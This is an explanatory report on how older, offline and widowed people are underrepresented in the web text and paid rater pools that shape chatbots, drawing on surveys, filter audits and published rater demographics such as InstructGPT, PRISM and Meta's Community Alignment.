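# Groups missing from web text and rater pools, and how well AI models serve them

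## Which groups are meant, and how does a model learn from people?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The models get their knowledge and manner from text people have written, mostly on the web, and from the judgments of people whom companies pay to compare answers. Neither source represents the whole public. Older people, widowed people and people who do not use the internet may write little of the text and seldom rate answers.

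Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose answers the models matched least well. The researchers guessed that such people are hard to recruit as raters, which could help explain the poor match.

The guess combines claims that need separate evidence. A group's absence from the data may have no visible effect on how a model answers opinion polls. A model may also give a widow sound or wrong advice about her pension whether or not its poll answers resemble hers.

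### Where people enter the training

A model first learns to predict language from a pretraining corpus, a large body of text taken mostly from the web. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the corpus. Each token adds one term to the sum, whoever wrote it, so a group that wrote one word in a thousand supplies about a thousandth of the terms, unless developers deliberately repeat its text.

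In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the people who produce this text "data subjects" and count them as workers, although many do not know that they contribute.

Before training a model, developers remove duplicates and spam from the text they collect. They also commonly run a quality filter, a program that scores each page and drops those with low scores. Defining the filter requires deciding what good text looks like, and Ziems and colleagues identify this step as one way developers' own values can enter a model. A filter that scores polished prose highly might discard a rambling post from a bereavement forum, which is a loss if the aim is to capture how bereaved people write.

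After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet very good at answering questions. Developers usually train it to imitate sample answers first, and then bring in raters, who are people paid or invited to judge a model's answers. The people available for this work form the rater pool. A rater usually sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The records of these choices are called preference data.

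Developers use the preference data to train a second program that gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score highly. This process is called training from human feedback, and the standard formula has no term for who the rater is.

A hypothetical case shows how the make-up of the rater pool can change what a chatbot learns. Suppose that every rater over 65 prefers answer A, a patient, step-by-step explanation of a form, while 60% of younger raters prefer answer B, a short summary. In a pool of 100 with ten older raters, A gets 46 votes and B gets 54, so B receives the higher score and the chatbot moves towards summaries. With fifty older raters, A wins by 70 to 30. If both age groups had the same preferences, the mix of ages would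 not affect the result.

Raters also follow instructions. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers or the client who ordered the data often choose which values to favour, so a more varied pool of raters following the same instructions may make less difference than one would hope.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to gather, so developers replace some of them with AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgments, usually by following written principles. The people who write those principles have the most direct influence on this feedback. But the judging model was itself trained on a corpus and often on earlier human ratings, so gaps in either may carry over into its judgments.

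Finally, people shape a product by using it. Companies can learn from users' conversations, complaints and thumbs-up ratings, and they see which requests are common. People who never use a chatbot contribute none of this information.

### Older, offline, widowed

"Older people" here means people aged 65 and over, because many American surveys start their last age bracket there. The bracket is crude because it groups a 66-year-old consultant who works online all day with a 95-year-old nursing-home resident. Some organisations start at 50 instead, so their figures describe a population that is younger and more likely to be online.

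Offline people do not use the internet, or use it too little to leave text or join a rating platform. A man who goes online only to talk to his daughter on her tablet every Sunday is offline by this definition.

A life-event group consists of people who share an event or a status that follows from one, such as widowhood, retirement, caring for a spouse or imprisonment. Grouping people by event and grouping them by status give slightly different groups. In a survey that asks about marital status, a woman whose husband died twenty years ago counts as widowed, but a man who has remarried since his wife died does not, nor does anyone whose partner died before they married.

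An 82-year-old widow who has never owned a computer is older, offline and widowed. This overlap makes results hard to interpret. Widowed people tend to be old, so if a model matches their opinions badly, the reason may be their age rather than their widowhood. Only a comparison of widowed and married people of the same age could separate the two. The overlap is far from complete, since a 41-year-old widower may post online every day and a 30-year-old prisoner may have no internet access.

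The distinction matters for anyone trying to fill the gap. A company that sets a quota for raters over 65 on a web platform will fill it with people like the 66-year-old consultant and miss people like the 82-year-old widow.

Text that a group wrote is also different from text that other people wrote about it. The web has plenty of text about widows, such as benefit guides, medical papers, advice columns and novels. A charity's page on survivor's pensions may be accurate and complete even if its author has never been widowed. A widow's forum post about a faulty boiler counts as text by the group, though it has nothing to do with widowhood.

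Text about a group may be enough for a model to learn the facts, but it is less useful for learning what the group's members think, what they would ask first, or which well-meant phrases they dread. If a model had learned from too little writing by widows, that would be a reason to check its opinions and tone before doubting its account of the pension rules.

### Who has a chance of being asked

Gaps like these cause what survey researchers call coverage error, the error that arises when part of a population has no chance of entering the data. For example, if a bank uses its phone app to ask customers whether they would miss their local branch, customers without the app cannot answer.

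Suppose 700 of the branch's 1,000 customers have the app, and 20% of them need the branch, compared with 80% of the 300 without the app. Then 38% of all customers need the branch, but a survey in the app would give 20% even if everyone who has it replied. The error is the share of people left out multiplied by the difference between the two groups (0.3 × 60 = 18 points), so running the survey for longer doesn't reduce it.

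Nonresponse is a different failure, in which people could have answered but did not because they were busy, ill, suspicious or bored. If 100 of the 700 app users reply, and most of those are annoyed about the closure, the result leans towards their view. Reminders and small payments can reduce nonresponse, but a reminder in the app will not reach people who don't have it.

The bank could instead draw names at random from its full customer list and contact those people by mail or phone. That would be a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, unlike a panel that people join by choice. Some people still won't reply, which is called nonresponse, but the bank knows whom it asked and can follow up with those who haven't answered.

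Short of that, it could weight the replies, for example by counting each older app user twice. Weighting works to the extent that older people with the app resemble those without it, but the two groups probably differ in whether they need a branch.

Neither a pretraining corpus nor the usual rater pool is a probability sample. Developers gather the text that exists, and rating platforms hire from the people who sign up. For offline people, the problem is mainly coverage, which more web pages or more raters from the same platforms will not fix. For older people who are online but would never think of rating chatbots for money, the problem is closer to nonresponse.

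### Use of chatbots by age

The question has become more pressing because more older people now use these systems. AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, surveyed adults in September and October 2025 and found that 30% of those aged 50 and over used AI in some form, up from 18% in 2024. In the same age group, 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, another 21% were interested in using them, and 59% were not interested.

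AARP ran that survey online, so it is a real example of the bank's problem. AARP weights this yearly survey's results to national benchmarks, but weighting cannot supply the answers of people who never go online. For a separate survey on digital skills in April 2026, AARP used a nationally representative panel of people over 50 and contacted them in more than one way. That design is better suited to reaching people who use the internet little or not at all.

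In Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those over 65 said that they ever use a chatbot. Both figures are higher than AARP's 19% for everyone over 50. This is surprising because one would expect an online survey like AARP's to overstate chatbot use, while Pew recruits its panel mainly through random draws of home addresses. But the surveys were some months apart, and "ever use" includes people who have tried a chatbot only occasionally, so timing and wording probably account for more of the difference than coverage does.

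| Age | Ever use a chatbot, 2024 | Ever use a chatbot, February 2026 | Use one daily, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

These figures come from Pew Research Center, which changed its question between surveys, so the rise since 2024 is only approximate. Chatbot use differs much more by age than by race. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 46% of white adults, 49% of Black adults and 49% of Hispanic adults used chatbots.

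OpenAI's records for ChatGPT count messages, whereas the surveys count people. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individuals' accounts worldwide and groups messages by users' self-reported age. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the underlying files. People aged 65 and over sent 0.9% of messages in July 2024 and 2.7% in September 2026. The share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6% over the same period, but they still sent about eleven times as many messages as the oldest group.

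OpenAI's age data leave out users who state no age, and users can state a false one. The data also measure shares of messages, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones, and few older people are heavy users.

Rijo reports that OpenAI excludes from the sample people who have refused to let their data be used for training. The sample therefore roughly represents the consumer conversations that OpenAI is free to learn from. On that basis, people over 65 supply about one in forty of those messages.

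Older people ask AI about serious matters. In an online AARP survey, 41% of AI users over 50 had asked it about health. OpenAI is also trying to attract older users. Its *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life* announced free workshops in September 2026 for 1,000 older adults in ten American cities, and suggested using ChatGPT to understand a confusing bill or spot a scam.

In Pew Research Center's survey, 77% of Americans over 65 did not use chatbots, and only one in five had heard a lot about them. AI models may still affect these older people through someone else's use. Ziems and colleagues call people affected in this way "indirect stakeholders" and give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to help take clinical notes.

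## How much of the text that models learn from did these groups write?

Nobody can count how many words in a pretraining corpus were written by older or widowed people, because a corpus does not record who its authors were. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages that stores each page with its address and the date it was copied. A page may include a name or username, but it seldom gives a date of birth and hardly ever a marital status.

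Researchers can look for authors who mention their age. Posts on the discussion site Reddit, for example, sometimes open with the writer's age and sex. Authors who do this aren't a representative sample, because people have more reason to state their age when asking for dating advice than when answering a question about lawnmowers.

Records of age were also poor for photographs. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the documentation of 92 collections of face images that computing researchers had used. Only 24 gave any information about age, and in some collections online workers had guessed the ages from the pictures. Five collections explicitly included people over 65, and one included people over 85.

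The audit is now five years old and provides little evidence about text. The 68 collections with no age information may include older faces. Researchers also chose whose faces to collect, often those of volunteers or celebrities, whereas a text corpus includes most of what a crawler can reach. But with both faces and text, it is hard to check which age groups are missing if nobody records age.

### Estimating a share

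A group's share of the text depends on how many people belong to it, what fraction of them are online, how much each of those people posts, and how much of that text survives the developers' filters. Multiplying these four numbers gives the group's surviving text, and dividing by the total for all groups gives its share:

share of group g = (N_g × o_g × t_g × s_g) / (the sum of the same product over every group)

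N is the number of people, o is the fraction of them online, t is the amount of text each online person posts, and s is the fraction of that text that survives.

For example, people over 65 make up about 23% of American adults, according to the Census Bureau's population estimates for 2024. Pew Research Center found in the first half of 2026 that 89% of them use the internet, compared with about 99% of younger adults. No official source gives the other two inputs, so the example assumes that younger internet users post three times as much as older ones and that filters treat both groups alike.

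| Input | Over 65 | 18 to 64 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American adults | 23% | 77% | Official estimate, Census Bureau |
| Fraction online | 89% | 99% | Survey, Pew Research Center |
| Text posted per person online | 1 unit | 3 units | Assumption |
| Fraction surviving filters | Same | Same | Assumption |

The older group then supplies 23 × 0.89 × 1 = 20.5 units and the younger group 77 × 0.99 × 3 = 228.7 units. Older people's share is 20.5 / 249.2, or about 8%, roughly a third of their share of the adult population.

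In a country where most people are online, nearly all the uncertainty about a group's share of the text comes from how much its members post, which nobody has measured. If every American over 65 went online tomorrow and posted at the same rate as those already online, their share would rise only from 8% to 9%. It would be 21% if older users posted as much as younger ones, and under 3% if they posted a tenth as much.

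The factor of three is a guess based on time spent online. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*, found that 14% of people over 65 said they were online almost constantly, compared with 33% of those aged 50 to 64 and 63% of those under 30. But time online is an imperfect measure of how much people write, because someone who is online all day may only scroll, and a retired engineer who is online for an hour a day may spend it writing long forum answers.

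The example also treats the web as if private individuals wrote all of it. Companies, charities and public bodies publish a great deal, and most of the people they pay to write are below retirement age. Counting that text would probably lower the older group's share further.

The age of the pages also complicates the estimate, because a corpus can contain pages from many years. In 2005, according to Pew Research Center, 28% of Americans over 65 were online, compared with 79% of those aged 30 to 49. Pages from that period therefore contain little writing by people who were old then, and more by people who are old now. A woman who blogged at 45 in 2005, for example, is 66 in 2026. Her posts count as text by today's older people, but a model can't learn her current views on retirement from them.

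### Who is offline

Worldwide, 2 billion people do not use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Where two-thirds of the population is offline, the second input in the formula matters as much as any other, and people of every age are missing as a result.

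Age makes less difference in the global figures, with 86% of people aged 15 to 24 online and 74% of everyone else. But "everyone else" includes small children and 30-year-olds as well as 80-year-olds, so the gap between young and old people could be much larger.

European figures can hide the same gap, in this case because the underlying survey excludes people over 74. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) reports that 4% of people in the European Union spent the whole of 2025 offline, and that around 10% in Croatia, Portugal and Greece had never used the internet.

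Belgium's statistical office surveyed people beyond that limit, aged 75 to 89, for the first time in 2024. According to The Brussels Times' *One-third of over-74s have never been online*, 35% of them had never used the internet, while 96% of people aged 16 to 74 were users. The share of people who are offline also rises with age in Germany, according to osna.fm's *Over 2.1 Million Adults Still Have Never Used the Internet*, and in Britain, according to *A demographic deep dive into internet adoption* by the communications regulator Ofcom.

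| Country and year | What the figure counts | Older group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | Does not use the internet | About 11% of over-65s | About 1% of ages 18–29 |
| Germany, 2025 | Has never used it | 10% of ages 65–74 | 1% of ages 25–44 |
| Belgium, 2024 | Has never used it | 35% of ages 75–89 | At most 4% of ages 16–74 |
| Britain, 2024 | Has no internet at home | 22% of over-75s | 3% of ages 16–74 |

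The rows measure different things, so the countries cannot be ranked from them. Still, the American and German figures suggest that most people in their late sixties are online. The large gap appears after 75. In Britain, 6% of adults had no internet at home in 2026, and two-thirds of them were over 75, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have...* (2026).

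Widows are probably offline more often than widowers. In the Belgian survey, 52% of women aged 75 to 89 used the internet, compared with 69% of men, and most widowed people of that age are women.

Poverty adds to the effect of age. Pew Research Center found that 91% of Americans with household incomes under $30,000 were online, compared with 99% of those with $100,000 or more. In Ofcom's 2024 figures, 15% of people in the lowest British social grade, which includes pensioners living on the state pension alone, had no internet at home, down from 40% in 2019. Among people over 75, the share without internet at home fell from 47% to 22% over the same period.

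Some of these trends partly reflect changes in survey methods. Pew's figure for Americans over 65 rose from 75% in 2021 to 88% in 2023, and between those surveys Pew switched from phone interviews to web and mail. Ofcom went back to interviewing everyone face to face in 2026. Its *Technology Tracker 2026 technical report* (2026) explains that it did so because this gives "the best representation of the offline population".

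Among people who didn't go online at home, 43% had asked someone else to do something online for them, according to ISPreview's account of Ofcom's 2025 research. When a grandson renews his grandmother's parking permit online, she gets the service, but the form he fills in adds none of her own words to the text that models learn from.

### Who writes on the open web

Most people who are online write little in public. According to Eurostat, 16% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had expressed an opinion on a civic or political matter online in 2025. Many people post only on social media, and fewer now post even there. IBC, a media-industry outlet, reports Ofcom's finding that 49% of British adults who use social media post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Sharing a photograph with a private family group counts towards that 49%, although a web crawler will never collect the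 photograph.

There are few firm figures on the ages of people who write for particular sites. Wikipedia doesn't require editors to give their age, and what is known about them comes mainly from voluntary surveys. Reddit's users are younger than the general public, but a small minority of contributors writes most of the text on both sites, so the ages of users don't show how much of the text each age group wrote.

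Personal websites give more information about their writers, since many have a page where the owners describe themselves. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected such pages from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl, and classed about a quarter of the sites as the work of individuals and the rest as the work of organisations. The individuals most often described themselves as artists, designers, writers, photographers or people in similar jobs. The researchers did not extract ages. Among the roles that people gave themselves, "mother" appeared about 76,000 times, "mom" 69,000 and "wife" 53,000. No word for a widowed or retired person is among the fifty most common roles, although a retired teacher may write "teacher".

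### What the filters remove

Wikipedia and Reddit also matter because developers have used them to decide which other pages to keep. To build a common kind of quality filter, a developer gathers two piles of text. One pile is text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. The other is ordinary text from Common Crawl. A simple program then learns a weight wᵢ for each word, positive if the word is more typical of the good pile and negative if it is more typical of the other. A new page gets the score

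1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where xᵢ measures how much the page uses word i and b is a constant. The developer keeps pages with high scores, or samples them more often. "Quality" in this sense means resemblance to the chosen pile, so the tastes of Reddit's fairly young users can affect whether an older person's website stays in.

Other filters use fixed rules. Those from Gopher, a 2021 Google DeepMind model, drop pages that have fewer than 50 words, repeat too much text, or lack common English words such as "the" and "with". A widow's forty-word tribute would fail the length rule on its own page but would probably pass as part of a long forum thread. Separate filters check whether a page is in English.

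Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on a random page from each website in their dataset and compared the results across the roles that site owners had given themselves in their self-descriptions. To find the roles, they labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a model to pick out phrases such as "I am a designer and mother". They analysed 780 roles that each occurred at least 1,000 times. In one test they removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores, so a role that lost more than 10% of its pages did worse than average.

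Of the roles that site owners used to describe themselves, the words for mothers relate most clearly to a life event. The filter trained to recognise Wikipedia text removed 20% of pages from sites whose owners called themselves "momma", 19% for "mama" and "mommy", and 18% for "mummy", about twice the average. A filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 21% for "mommy", 25% for "quilter" and 19% for "knitter". Quilting and knitting are popular with retired people, but the study cannot show how old these quilters and knitters were.

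The mothers' pages probably scored low because of their subject and style. An encyclopaedia has few chatty first-person stories about toddlers, and the Wikipedia filter gave low scores to blogs in general. An English-language filter gave the opposite result. When only its top-scoring 10% of pages were kept, 29% of the "mummy" pages stayed in, almost three times the average.

The published lists of the roles that did best and worst include none that mean widowed, retired or caring for a relative without pay. "Caregiver" appears elsewhere in the study as an example of a paid job. The missing roles may have ranked in the middle or been too rare to analyse.

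Almost every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations have editors to polish their text. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. This weakens the suspicion that filters mainly remove ordinary people's writing, at least for people who own a website. People who only post on forums have no "about" page, so the study doesn't include them.

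Other evidence gives reason to worry about particular groups. As Lucy and colleagues note, Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that a copy of GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that a filter for captioned images removed data from older women at a higher rate. Neither result shows how a text filter affects older people's writing.

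If filters removed 20% of older people's text instead of 10%, as they did with the "momma" pages, older people's share in the earlier example would fall from 8.2% to 7.4%. That is a much smaller change than plausible differences in posting could produce. A stricter filter could lower the share further. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter on its own, whereas developers apply several in a row. Companies often don't publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests on their newest models.

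### Absence, group by group

A small share of a training corpus can still be a lot of text. One millionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus is ten million tokens, or about 75 books of 100,000 words each. A group that wrote only that much could still give a model plenty of examples of how its members talk about their lives, so it is inaccurate to describe several of these groups as absent.

New parents are the clearest case of a group that has written a lot of public text, though the filters may remove some of it. Mumsnet, a British forum for parents, has been running since 2000, and parents publicly discuss feeding, sleep and divorce on many similar sites.

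Bereaved people also write a good deal, on Reddit boards for grief and for widowed people, on forums hosted by charities, and in blogs, tributes and published memoirs. The people who write these are unlikely to be typical of the bereaved. A 38-year-old whose husband died suddenly may go online because she can find nobody nearby in the same position, while an 82-year-old widow may have three widowed neighbours and no computer. A model could therefore learn a lot about grief, but mostly from people widowed young. Some bereaved people also talk in private groups that crawlers cannot enter.

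Forums for families affected by dementia contain detailed accounts of getting a parent to wash, or of the first night in a nursing home. These posts describe the person with dementia almost entirely in the carer's words, and the carer may be posting on a bad night. Carers who spend every hour at a bedside and have no time to post leave no account.

Retired people's writing is harder to identify because it is seldom about retirement. They may post about gardening, family history or a local planning dispute without mentioning that they have stopped work. A search for "I am retired" would miss most of these posts and make the group seem to have written less than it has.

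Digitised books and newspapers add writing by older and widowed people of earlier generations, including memoirs, published diaries and letters to the editor. Developers can use the oldest of it freely because its copyright has expired. But a widow writing in 1910 had no state pension in most countries, and she did not have to close an online bank account. Her diary may help a model describe loss, but it would be a poor guide to what a widow in 2026 needs or believes. More recent memoirs are a better guide, though many are by professional writers.

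Prisoners contribute much less text to the web. Many prisons ban or ration internet access, so prisoners' writing mostly gets online when someone outside publishes it. *San Quentin News*, a newspaper written by prisoners in California, has a website, and the American Prison Writing Archive puts prisoners' essays online. Both favour people who write well and want readers. Former prisoners can post freely, but they are writing about prison from memory, and some have good reason not to mention their imprisonment under their own names.

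People who have never been online leave the least text. Their words may survive in a digitised letter, a court record or an interview that a historian transcribed. Otherwise, a corpus contains what relatives, journalists and officials wrote about them. The claim that a group is missing from web text is most accurate for these people, and the Belgian figures suggest that in some rich countries they still make up about a third of those over 75.

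## Who rates models' answers, and why are older and offline people rarely among them?

A company that hires raters can ask them how old they are, whereas the people who write web pages are mostly unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the raters who worked on models they described in 2022, and published the answers.

### The published record

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the raters who worked on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those 19, 14 were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and nobody was 65 or over.

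The ages of the other contractors, about half the team, are unknown. If four of the 40 had been over 65 and replies had come in at random, the chance that none of the four replied would have been only 7%. If just one had been over 65, the chance of no reply from that person would have been about 50%. So people over 65 probably made up less than a tenth of the team, but there may have been one or two.

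In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with Anthropic's model and picked the better of two answers at each step. A core of 28 people gave more than 80% of the feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares several early rater pools, and according to its figures, 25 of these 28 people were under 45 and none were 55 or older.

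*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documents, gives a lower figure for Anthropic, with about 80% of raters aged 45 or younger. Anthropic published two sets of demographic figures, which may explain the difference. Chalkidis also writes that the vast majority of raters in the early projects were under 35. That fits OpenAI's 19 raters, but only 13 of Anthropic's 28 were under 35.

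*LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022), a paper on an early Google chatbot, reports a similar gap. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the chatbot's raters, which the paper describes as "to be expected given the sourcing methods".

Developers released much less information with later models. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) using ten questions, including how the developer chose and prepared its raters. The documents run up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, but only the early OpenAI and Anthropic papers gave raters' ages.

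| Models | What the developer disclosed about its raters, according to Chalkidis |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Number, hiring, screening, age, gender, nationality, education |
| GPT-4 and later | Nothing further |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Hiring, age, gender, ethnicity, education |
| Claude 3 and Claude 4 | That outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Gemini 1 | That Google considers age and other diversity for "certain" data projects |
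| Llama 2 | Tests of reading, writing and agreement with Meta's guidelines, but no ages or headcount |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing |

It is unclear from Google's statement about Gemini whether those projects included preference data. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, far more than 40 people could easily produce. Its rater pool was therefore probably much larger than OpenAI's, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether its raters were older.

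Chalkidis suggests reasons for the silence besides commercial secrecy: developers now write mostly about new abilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on AI feedback. The figure of 75% under 35 comes from 19 people who worked on a model in 2022, so it can't be taken as the age profile of the people who rate current chatbots.

University researchers don't always ask raters their age either. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) has no ages for its raters and instead cites a 2018 study, which found that about 80% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were born after 1970.

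### Data sets that tried to be broader

PRISM, the data set that Kirk and colleagues built, is the best-known attempt to widen the pool. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants talked with 21 models on subjects of their own choosing and scored the answers. The researchers matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained.

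Kirk and colleagues also list the ages of raters for Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, and for an Anthropic project in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

| Rater pool | People who answered the survey | Under 35 | 55 and over | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 28 | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic's harmful-answer project | 115 | 25% | 16% | 2% |
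| Sparrow | 533 | 48% | 12% | 3% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 50% | 20% | 7% |

PRISM had the largest share of people over 65, but half its participants were under 35, a slightly larger share than in Anthropic's main pool. The project that asked people to provoke harmful answers had the fewest raters under 35, so hiring online doesn't always produce a very young pool.

The 106 people over 65 in PRISM may also be unusual for their age. Among participants of all ages, 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Few Americans over 65 had tried a chatbot at the time, so Prolific's older members were probably more familiar with the technology than most people their age.

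PRISM is one of the few preference datasets that record marital status. Of its 1,500 participants, 21 were widowed, 104 were retired, and 58% had never married. Twenty-one people are too few to say much about what widowed people prefer. Even in a random sample of that size, if half chose one answer, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. Comparing them with married people of the same age would be even harder.

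Of PRISM's participants, 50.8% were non-religious and another 4.7% were agnostic, though the researchers made some judgment calls in sorting people's own descriptions into these categories. This may matter for questions about death and mourning.

Smaller projects had similar trouble. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), the researchers hired 35 people with teaching experience on Prolific and reserved seven places for people aged 50 or over. The oldest rater was 74, but the median age was 34. Volunteers can be younger than paid raters. Ziems and colleagues describe a volunteer data set whose contributors had a median age of 26 and were 89.1% men.

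Some researchers see a young pool as an advantage. In *HPSv3* (2025), a data set of image preferences, 89% of raters were between 18 and 40, and the paper credits them with knowing current fashions. That knowledge is more relevant to judging pictures of clothes than to judging a letter about a care home.

### What happened when Meta recruited older raters

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe how they tried to recruit a broader pool of raters, and are frank about what went wrong. They built Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in five countries. To capture a wider range of values, they also made the answers that raters compared more varied than usual. They gave a data-labelling company targets for raters' age, gender, education and ethnicity, and the company began collecting ratings in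 April 2025.

The company could usually invite the right mix of people but had trouble getting them to complete the work. Raters over 55 had "significant difficulties with the annotation tooling", needed help by live video call, and often finished late or not at all. The first round ended well short of the targets, so the researchers ran a second in September and October for the groups they had missed.

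This was the age profile after both rounds:

| Country | Raters | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over | Aged 55 and over in the balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 41.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| Italy | 531 | 48.4% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Brazil | 703 | 51.2% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| France | 505 | 44.8% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| India | 1,192 | 74.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |

About 273 of the 3,603 raters, or 7.6%, were 55 or over. The share was higher in the United States, at 12.2%, but people over 65 alone make up about 23% of American adults. The oldest age band starts at 55, so the data don't show how many raters were over 65.

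The balanced subsets in the last column have higher shares of older raters, but no extra older people. To build them, the researchers chose raters whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity came close to the targets. France has about 39 raters aged 55 or over in both the full data and the balanced subset, and Italy has about 47 in both. The older raters' shares rose because the researchers left out younger raters, and in both countries the researchers still had to accept a wider margin for the oldest group.

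Most of the older people who joined went on to complete a reasonable number of conversations. A stricter version of the balanced subset, limited to raters who completed at least ten, includes about 44 of the 47 older Italians and 34 of the 39 older people in France. This suggests that the main difficulty was getting older people started.

The age targets were also low, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to match the people who use generative AI in each country. A company has good reason to ask its users what they like, but if some older people avoid chatbots because the answers don't suit them, a pool that matches current users will leave out the people who could explain why.

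The choice of topics may limit what the data can show about older raters. The researchers prepared 1,146 prompts in English so that many people could rate the same answers. A model drafted most of these prompts, and the researchers told it to avoid physical health, emotional health and politics. Raters could still raise these topics in their own prompts. But older users often ask about health, and the shared prompts include few health questions on which to compare older raters with younger ones.

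### Where older people drop out

Joining the platform is the first obstacle. To become a rater, someone has to hear of the work, open an account, and take payment online, which rules out people who are offline.

New members of a platform may then be shut out of the better tasks. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set about how AI assistants handle private information, used only Prolific members with a degree, an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 200 earlier submissions. A 70-year-old who joined last week and did four studies a week would need about a year to reach 200. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 project favoured the most active workers on Mechanical Turk. Such rules keep out careless people and fraudsters, but also anyone who does this work only occasionally.

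Some developers also test whether candidates agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag offensive text and rank answers, and looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' choices. Suppose 60% of the test questions have an obvious answer and 40% are matters of taste. A candidate who gets all the obvious ones right and shares the researchers' taste 70% of the time would score 88%. One who shares it only 30% of the time would score 72% and probably be rejected. If older candidates' tastes differed more from the researchers', the test would reject more of them, even if nobody considered age.

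Older people may fail screening tests more often, but nobody has published pass rates by age. This can't be the main explanation, because Anthropic did not screen its raters for agreement and still had nobody aged 55 or over among its 28 main raters. Most older people were probably missing before any test took place.

The work can be awkward. In Community Alignment, raters read four answers, chose one, wrote a follow-up question and repeated the process, sometimes explaining their choices in writing. According to the instructions, answers could take minutes to appear and the page had two scrollbars. Someone with poor eyesight or a tremor may find this exhausting.

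Raters also had to complete ten training tasks, some of which contained attention tests. One type of test paired a request for a school science essay with one essay and three irrelevant answers, including one about booking a cruise. Raters who failed twice were removed. The researchers removed more than 350 people for failing various quality checks, but they do not report ages, so it is unclear whether older raters were more likely to fail.

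In PRISM, 104 of the 1,500 participants completed the opening survey but have no conversations in the data. Kirk and colleagues published the participants' profiles, so another researcher could check whether these 104 were older than the rest.

Language is another barrier outside English-speaking countries. Community Alignment's raters judged answers in French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi or English, but all had to read instructions and write their explanations in English. Zhang and colleagues say this probably made it harder to find people with less schooling. It may well have also excluded some older people in countries where fewer of their generation learned English at school.

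Low pay is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems, since raising it does not help people who cannot use the rating page. PRISM paid £9 an hour and PrivacyAlign £10, which may not tempt a retired person with a reasonable pension. But Community Alignment paid $28 to $90, depending on the rater's country and education, and still found few people over 55.

Finally, some groups go uncounted because nobody asks about them. OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. Community Alignment's published tables add political leaning, but neither source gives figures for marital status or religion. A company with records like these doesn't know whether any of its raters are widowed, so it can't ask its supplier to recruit more of them.

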